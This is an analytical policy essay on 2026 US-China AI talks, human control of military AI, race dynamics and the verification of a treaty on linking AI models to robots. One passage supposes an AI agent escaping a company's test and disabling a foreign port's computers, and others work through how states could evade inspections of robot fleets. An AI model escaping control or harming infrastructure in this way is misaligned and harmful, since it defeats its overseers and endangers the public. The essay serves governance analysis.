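After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned talks as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. The first session took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September.

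Each government then published its own announcement of the results of the Washington summit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House said the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's dangers and advantages. China's State Council used almost the same wording but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts also announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI. The difference in terms does no harm in an announcement, but a treaty would need a shared definition.

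Both announcements are political statements. Outsiders can check whether the delegations meet, and each government can check whether the other answers a call, but checking whether a government has reported every serious incident is much harder. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later the details were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

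The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and disables the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by American intelligence. If American officials called within the hour, named the company and explained how to stop the agent, they could persuade China not to retaliate. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call, so the explanation would have to include evidence that Chinese engineers could test.

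Bessent has said future sessions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither list includes robots, though an agent that took over a warehouse's machines would presumably count as an incident.

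The dialogue is formally part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng set it up under the economic consultations they already led. Unlike the officials in Geneva, both are senior enough to get a quick answer from their leaders. But a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks too.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

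Trump and Xi met again on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said in the interview that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

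These three versions would have different effects on the drone from the earlier example, which searches an area for two hours and destroys any rocket launcher it finds. The first would require a person to take part in each decision to fire. The second would probably allow the drone to fire alone, because destroying one launcher is hardly a major action. The third would require a person only to launch the operation.

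The Chinese wording is broader and vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding Bessent described. The understanding therefore has even less formal standing than the nuclear statement, which both governments published. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work, so there is nothing specific to check.

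American military policy would hardly have to change. In June, Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping their systems "steerable" and "controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

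China's armed forces also want AI to speed up their decisions, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He told VOA that the two governments should define which decisions must remain with people, because commanders under wartime pressure could otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has to approve 60 targets an hour is "involved" in every decision but, with one minute for each, can hardly question many of them.

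Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but this is unconfirmed. Xinhua's account does not contain the phrase, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump's remarks make it likely that he and Xi discussed joint rules, but not that they agreed on any.

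### Opposition to global rules and the new chip controls

Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". He can hold this view and still want joint guardrails with Xi, because an arrangement between two leaders needs no international body and he could easily abandon it. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak.

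Beijing has not offered to slow AI development either. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to AFP. Xi did not say this himself, but spoke of a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good". Chinese statements about the summits call for coordination and human control but do not propose a slower pace, and China's industrial plans promote faster development.

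On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent computing power in data centres abroad, and the new rules restrict this remote access. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

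The dispute could easily spread. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and that China could again restrict exports of rare earths, which American industry needs. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Bessent is in an awkward position because he leads the AI dialogue and his department helped draft the chip restrictions.

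William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press the administration for stricter chip controls. That could strain the talks further and make an agreement with China harder to reach, even though the election improved the prospects for AI safety rules in the United States.

Chip controls also affect how China would interpret an American proposal for limits. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this that a joint limit on development would keep China in second place. American officials could reply that only a government with a secure lead can safely slow down, and that chip controls are therefore a precondition for limits. Both arguments are plausible, but the American one gives China little reason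 to sign.

### Two versions of the race argument

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins." If he is right, a government that accepts limits stakes its future on the other government's honesty. Opponents of an agreement conclude that neither side can slow down, because the other would get ahead.

Game theory offers two models of this situation. In both, each government chooses whether to limit AI development or race. The numbers rank the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American ranking first. In the prisoner's dilemma, each government likes best to race while the other holds back:

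| Prisoner's dilemma | China limits | China races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **United States limits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China limits (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for China, so both race and end up with 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get from joint limits. Trust does not help, because each government would want to break its promise even if it knew the other would keep its own.

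The assurance game changes one preference. Each government now likes joint limits best, perhaps because it believes that an AI system out of control would endanger the country that built it as well as its rival:

| Assurance game | China limits | China races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **United States limits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now each government wants to do whatever the other does. Either joint limits or a race is stable once both sides expect it, so the result depends on how much the governments trust each other.

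The amount of trust needed can be calculated if the numbers are treated as amounts instead of ranks. If the United States puts the probability that China will limit at *p*, then limiting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Limiting is better when *p* is above 50%. But falling behind a rival that cheats might be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, and the United States would then need to be more than 87.5% sure that China will limit. Two governments that sincerely want limits can therefore race out of fear. Reliable inspections could remove much of that fear, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma there would also need to be a penalty for cheating.

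The prisoner's dilemma is less hopeless if the governments play it repeatedly. Suppose that after each round there is an 80% chance of another, which gives five rounds on average, and that each side will race permanently once the other has cheated. Keeping to the limits earns 3 points a round, or 15 in total. Cheating at the start earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the other four, or 12 in total. If the chance of another round is only 20%, keeping to the limits earns 3.75 and cheating earns 4.5. Trump's remark implies that there will be no second round. If AI instead brings a series of temporary leads, the threat of retaliation could be enough to sustain an agreement.

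### Telling the two games apart

Statements alone will not show which game the governments are in, because in either one a government would say it was willing to stop if the other did. The chip controls do not show it either, because a government might impose them to win or because it wanted joint limits but did not trust China to keep them.

A government's actions after it has been reassured would be better evidence of its preferences. If American inspectors confirmed that China had stopped some risky kind of training, the United States could carry on with it, in which case the prisoner's dilemma would describe American preferences better, or stop too, in which case the assurance game would describe them better. Offers that are hard to fake, such as letting foreign experts into a country's own laboratories, are also informative. A smaller test is already possible, because either government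 could use the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure at one of its own companies before the other side found out.

It also matters whether officials think a lead in AI is safe for the country that has it. Bessent treats a lead as protection when he argues for staying ahead, and that view fits the prisoner's dilemma. Trump has said much the same, but on 20 November he also said of super intelligence that "it may be too super", a worry that fits the assurance game.

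The United States or China may want mutual restraint while the other sees an opportunity to gain an advantage, and each will find it hard to tell from outside what the other intends. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for an agreement. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme.

### Why robots are harder than nuclear command

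The payoffs can differ between uses of AI. A president who keeps control of nuclear weapons loses nothing by it, even if the other country gives the decision to a machine. A government loses almost nothing by joining an incident channel, since it can decide what to report. Neither commitment takes sales away from a company, requires a vote in Congress or lets in foreign inspectors. Both therefore fall within each country's win-set, the agreements its domestic approvers would accept. Bessent made a similar distinction when he said that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

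Both governments want to lead the commercial robot industry, and each has recently restricted robot trade with the other. Each would therefore resist a limit that fell mainly on its own companies. Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". An incident channel would easily meet that condition, but a cap on robots probably would not if he believes the industry's forecasts.

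In both countries, the people who would have to approve a treaty on robots have reasons to resist it. American lawmakers were close to a deal to ban Chinese cars when the leaders met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times, so they would probably not welcome a treaty that let in Chinese robots. Xi faces no opposition party, but his ministries and local governments have put money and prestige into robotics. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects the two sides to begin with something easy, and says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade is simpler to advance than AI or chip controls.

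Both governments might still be able to win domestic approval for some measures on robots. They could use the new channel to warn each other about software faults that make robots dangerous, since the same models and components are often used in both countries. Manufacturers might resist even this if they feared that the other government would use a warning as an excuse to ban their products.

### The G20 summit in Miami

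Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, on 14 and 15 December 2026. Xi said in September that he intended to go, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Trump said on 4 December that he expected China to be represented, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026).

The G20 as a whole is unlikely to produce limits on AI or robots. The United States, which holds the presidency, has cut the 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The agenda centres on deregulation, energy and technological innovation, including AI. The United States also decided not to invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). Patrick (2026), in *G20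 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, had already reported in July that sources saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

AI will compete with trade for attention even in the two leaders' own meeting. Reuters, in the report AsiaOne carries, expects them to discuss the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the truce. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits were unlikely to change relations substantively, though he did not estimate the chance of a binding agreement on AI. The promised guardrails will be an early test of his prediction, because Miami is the obvious place for the two governments to publish them.

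## What a treaty on linking models to robots would have to define and verify

Trump and Xi have promised joint guardrails on AI without explaining what they would contain. A treaty on physical AI integration would have to be much more specific, stating which models and machines it covers, what may connect them, and how each government could check that the others comply. Researchers have drafted treaties on advanced AI, but mainly to limit training models. None of the drafts below has an article on robots.

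### What the existing drafts limit

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would be strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

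Governments would check compliance by tracking AI chips, because developers need thousands of them to train a leading model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would make sure nobody used them for prohibited training. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms and rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to detect violations.

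The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would leave robots largely unaffected. People could keep using existing models, so a company could connect one to as many robots as it liked. The coalition would also encourage safe AI built for one application, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out a similar treaty article by article. Its definition of AI includes systems that take actions in the physical world, but its limits again apply to training, chips and research. The rule on chips might unintentionally cover some robots. Suppose a warehouse has 200 robots, each with an on-board computer a tenth as powerful as an H100. Together they equal 20 H100s in one building, which is more than the draft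 allows outside a monitored site. The draft's examples are all data-centre equipment, but read literally, the rule would require the warehouse to register.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, starts from the same limit of 10²⁴ operations but also applies it to the deployment, possession and use of models. No one, including robot makers, could therefore run DeepSeek-R1 or anything larger. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later about an inspection agency. The treaty mentions an "embodied robot" only as an example in its definition of AI.

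Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, propose a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. One protocol could cover robots. But protocols can take a long time. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. Villalobos and Maas therefore want the convention to include specific, verified obligations from the start wherever states already agree, and to list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates.

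### Proposals aimed at the link itself

Few proposals would limit the connection between models and robots, and none of these treaty drafts would cap the number of robots. The closest is a set of possible rules from the American research organisation RAND. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, fear that an attacker could take over many robots at once. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Their options include these:

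- Mobile robots, cars and drones would run on narrow, specialised software, not on AGI.
- AGI could not build or download software that controls a robot unless a person authorised and supervised it.
- Robots could receive wireless signals only from authorised sources.
- Robots could update their software only at rest, through a cable at an authorised charging station.
- Manufacturers would give a robot only the computing power that its task requires.

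Vermeer and colleagues wrote these as options for American policymakers, not as treaty articles. They doubt that any comprehensive restriction would avoid harming economic competitiveness. They also expect some manufacturers to follow the letter of a ban while evading its purpose, and they warn that inspections would be hard to scale to so many robots.

A ban on AGI would also be difficult to use as a treaty rule because governments have no agreed test for AGI. A treaty could instead use the amount of computing used to train a model, as the other drafts do.

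### A sample clause applied to four machines

The following clause is invented for illustration:

> No party shall allow an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to direct a mobile machine without human approval.

The clause looks precise, but its effect on four common types of machine depends on words that it does not define.

| Machine | Does the clause cover it? | What an inspector could see | What could stay hidden |
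|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm bolted to the floor | No, because it is not mobile | The bolts | Nothing relevant to the clause |
| Humanoid with an on-board model | Only if the model is above the threshold | The body, the chip and, with the owner's help, the model file | How the developer trained the model |
| Robotaxi | Only if the driving model is above the threshold | The vehicle, its software version and its recorded data | Software installed after the visit |
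| Drone directed from a data centre | Yes, if the model is above the threshold | A radio on the drone and chips in the data centre | Which of the model's outputs go to the drone |

The word "mobile" excludes the factory arm, although the arm may be strong enough to kill someone. If its owner mounts it on a wheeled cart, the clause applies. "Mobile" also covers robot vacuum cleaners, so a treaty would need minimum values for weight, speed or force, like those in China's export controls.

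The word "trained" causes the difficulty for the humanoid. A common estimate of training operations is 6 × the number of parameters (the values a model learns) × the number of tokens (pieces of training data). A model with 3 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations, and the threshold is almost 300 times higher. Many models small enough to run on a robot would therefore be exempt.

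A larger on-board model with 70 billion parameters would be legal if trained on 15 trillion tokens (6.3 × 10²⁴ operations) and illegal if trained on 30 trillion (1.26 × 10²⁵). The two files would be the same size, so the inspector would need the developer's records to tell them apart. Developers also train small models on the outputs of large ones, and the clause does not settle whether the large model's operations count toward the small model's total.

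The threshold would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model with about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, well below the limit.

Robotaxis show why a treaty requiring human approval would have to define "approval". Every robotaxi would comply if a passenger could approve a trip by entering a destination, but driverless taxis would become illegal if a person had to approve each turn. The United Nations rules on driverless vehicles require a safety case and recorded data, which would give an inspector more to examine than exists for any humanoid robot.

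The drone is the clearest violation but the hardest to prove, because the drone and the model may be in different countries. The drone may contain only a radio and ordinary flight software. The commands would be a tiny part of the model's output in the data centre, and the operator could encrypt them.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. This could confirm that the model runs in a declared data centre, but not whether it is controlling a drone. To check that, an inspector would need the operator's logs, which an army would be very reluctant to share.

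### How quickly a fleet could change

Inspectors can count robots, but they can't tell by looking whether a robot is linked to a model, because the link is software that an update can add without changing anything on the outside. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be one update away from serving an adversary.

In arms control, breakout time is how long a state needs to gain a forbidden capability once it decides to break an agreement. Scher and colleagues discuss breakout time for AI training. A state that still had its chips might break out quickly, while one that had dismantled its chips and their supply chain might need a decade or more.

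A country could break out of a treaty on robots within days. Suppose it has 100,000 humanoids running small, approved models. It secretly starts connecting them to a prohibited model at a rate of 20,000 a day, and finishes in five days. Inspectors visit every 30 days, test a sample of robots and need ten more days to analyse the software. If the country starts just after a visit, the inspectors discover the change on day 40. By then the whole fleet has been using the prohibited model for 35 days.

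The treaty could slow the update and speed up detection. Suppose the robots accept updates only by cable, and 500 authorised stations can each update ten robots a day. Converting the whole fleet then takes 20 days. If inspectors visit every week and finish their analysis in three days, they discover the change by day 10, when half the fleet has yet to be converted.

A country could also convert only a small part of its fleet. If it converted 1,000 of the 100,000 robots (1%), a random sample of 60 would have about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have to test 299 robots to have a 95% chance of finding one.

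These figures all assume that inspectors see the robots as their owners normally run them. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a government would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The searches might stop someone from driving away with a rack of chips, but an operator could reinstall the approved model on a robot within an hour. Each robot would therefore need a tamper-resistant record of every model that had controlled it, though a state might still connect the robots in a way that bypassed the record.

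A short breakout time is less dangerous if the other side can respond as quickly. Two countries with similar fleets could both update them within days, so neither would gain much by moving first. A country with few robots could not build 100,000 in that time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty that caps training, partly because the fastest-built large data centre so far took about that long. A robot treaty would need a notice period based on how long the weaker side would take to build machines, which could be years. A cap on the number of robots would help by limiting what a country could gain from changing their software.

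### Which limits are easiest to check

The five limits below are in rough order of how easily an inspector could check them, from easiest to hardest.

| Limit | What inspectors would check | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | Factories, shipments and registers | Assembling robots from parts elsewhere |
| Listed uses, such as a ban on arming civilian robots | The robot at work | Changing the use after the visit |
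| On-board chips | The hardware in a sample of robots | Running the model remotely |
| Certified control software | A digital fingerprint of the installed files | Changing the files later |
| Human approval | Logs and working practices | Approving everything automatically |

Nuclear treaties offer a model for counting robots. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors could stay at certain facilities around the clock. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), they inspected every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. A long-range missile needs a very large container, but a humanoid robot fits in a crate the size of a person, so under the same rule inspectors at a robot factory would have to open almost every van.

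The treaty would also have to define a robot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a leading robotics association whose definition excludes drones and autonomous cars. A government that used this definition could leave two of the four machines above out of its count.

A limit on the chips inside robots would be practical because inspectors could open a sample of robots and identify the hardware. The treaty would also have to limit wireless connections, because a robot could otherwise use a larger model in a data centre. The chip-tracking methods in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) apply to specialised AI chips, so they would have to be extended to consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, which can also run a robot's model.

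To check certified software, an inspector would compute the software file's fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and compare it with the approved version's. This is quick and reveals no trade secrets. But a match shows only that the inspector received the approved file, so the robot's hardware would have to guarantee that the same file was controlling the motors.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres and chip factories as possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Both problems would be worse for robots because there are more of them, in more places, including homes.

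Human approval is the hardest to check. Its supporters want more than a click, and Human Rights Watch proposes a general duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. A log can show 400 clicks on "approve" in a shift, but it can't show that the person understood any of the decisions, and it might not show that the clicks came from a person.

A different approach would build the limit into the model. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey their users unless an instruction would breach a chosen treaty. States could then test the agent in advance and monitor it less afterwards, which might make the treaty acceptable to governments with secrets to protect. For example, a robot could refuse to move until someone approved its task.

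Inspectors would still have to confirm that the robot was running this agent, so the problem of updates would remain. The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic may also discourage American companies from voluntarily building such agents.

### The conditions for successful arms control

In a study of past attempts at arms control, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that success depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people think it is. Feasibility covers the social and political factors that determine whether an agreement can work.

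Limiting physical AI as a whole does badly on desirability because armies want more autonomous machines and most robots have peaceful uses, so a broad limit would burden civilians too. Scharre and Lamberth see AI's countless civilian uses as a major difference from landmines and missiles. The robot industry is also organised, and in July 2026 four trade associations signed a declaration in Barcelona to promote policies that speed up automation, according to IFR's *Global robotics industry joins forces to advocate for common automation strategies* (2026). Few people yet regard household robots as horrible, though a massacre by hijacked ones could quickly change that.

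According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), agreements are more likely to succeed if they draw clear lines, and harder to maintain if violations are difficult to verify, many actors have access to the technology, or one side's cheating gives others a reason to cheat.

The sample clause doesn't draw a clear line, and compliance would be hard to test. Access to robots would be easier to restrict than access to AI models. Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids, so a limit on the number of humanoids would need the consent of only a few governments. But anyone can download an open model such as Qwen, so a limit on linking models to robots would have to reach far more people. Cheating would also spread if governments believed that the leader in robotics would gain a lasting advantage, as the race argument assumes.

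Narrower limits are more practical. A rule against putting weapons on civilian robots is fairly clear, most manufacturers would lose little by it, and it forbids something people already find frightening. Inspectors could visit factories to check compliance with a ban on robots building other robots without human supervision. Neither rule would do much to limit general-purpose models controlling unarmed humanoid robots.

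### Agreements without inspections

Supporters of a treaty can reply that some agreements have lasted without inspections. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit but doesn't let anyone inspect satellites before launch. No state is known to have broken this rule. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspections either. Finke expects that even the major powers would comply with a treaty limiting AI, mainly to protect their reputations.

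These examples support a limit that requires governments to give up little. A nuclear weapon in orbit has few advantages over one on a submarine, so a state has little reason to cheat. The same might be true of a promise to keep humanoids out of nuclear command centres, but it is much less likely to be true of a limit that makes thousands of useful robots less capable than they could be.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspection system, so a member that finds cheating attractive can do it in secret, as the Soviet Union did. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries could not prove otherwise until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

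States later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel with AI and describes formal verification of the convention as politically unattainable after decades of negotiation.

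Robots share the main difficulty, since a laboratory can make vaccines or weapons with much the same equipment, and a humanoid can carry boxes or attack people with the same arms. But 100,000 robots are harder to hide than a few grams of bacteria because they need factories, spare parts and electricity, so a secret fleet would be hard to build. Secretly converting a legal fleet would be easier than what the Soviet laboratories had to do.

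Nuclear inspections provide some grounds for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, although weaker earlier systems had failed significantly. Its optimistic conclusions about AI apply mainly to training that requires a great deal of computing, which depends on large sites full of scarce chips, while connecting a finished model to a robot requires much less computing.

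### Where governments could negotiate

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all member states. The resolution scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Almost every country that buys robots can take part, and governments could use the meetings to agree on what counts as a robot or a serious accident. But the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, and it was created to discuss cooperation, not to negotiate a treaty. The United States is also unlikely to accept inspections there, because the Trump administration opposes "globalist" regulation.

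Other forums could each handle part of the subject:

| Forum | What it could handle | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Shared definitions and accident reports | Military robots, binding rules |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Autonomous weapons | Civilian robots |
| Council of Europe convention | Effects on human rights | National defence, product safety |
| US–China dialogue | Counting humanoids, reporting incidents | Other countries |
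| A body for robots modelled on the UN vehicle forum | Testing and certified software | Does not exist yet |

The Council of Europe's AI convention has the form of a binding treaty, but it would need a protocol to cover what the sample clause covers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the convention's risk rules apply to AI systems in general, not to the capabilities of general-purpose models. China took no part in drafting the convention.

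Using several forums would let governments start with whatever they could agree on, but it might produce competing treaties. Villalobos and Maas think the United States and its allies could write one on model safety that preserved their technological lead, while China and countries of the Global South wrote another that emphasised shared benefits. A robot certified under one treaty might be illegal under the other. Villalobos and Maas argue that a single framework convention could reduce this risk, and that states could reward compliance with access to their markets. The United States, for example, could readmit new robots from countries that complied.

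A new treaty would also have to settle who can order an inspection. Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of just the United States and China, which could add other countries later. The If Anyone Builds It draft has a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A simple majority could send inspectors to any member state, up to 20 times a year, so the other members could outvote the United States on an inspection of its own companies. American senators would probably prefer the smaller council, but India or Brazil would have little reason to admit inspectors from a council they had no seat on.
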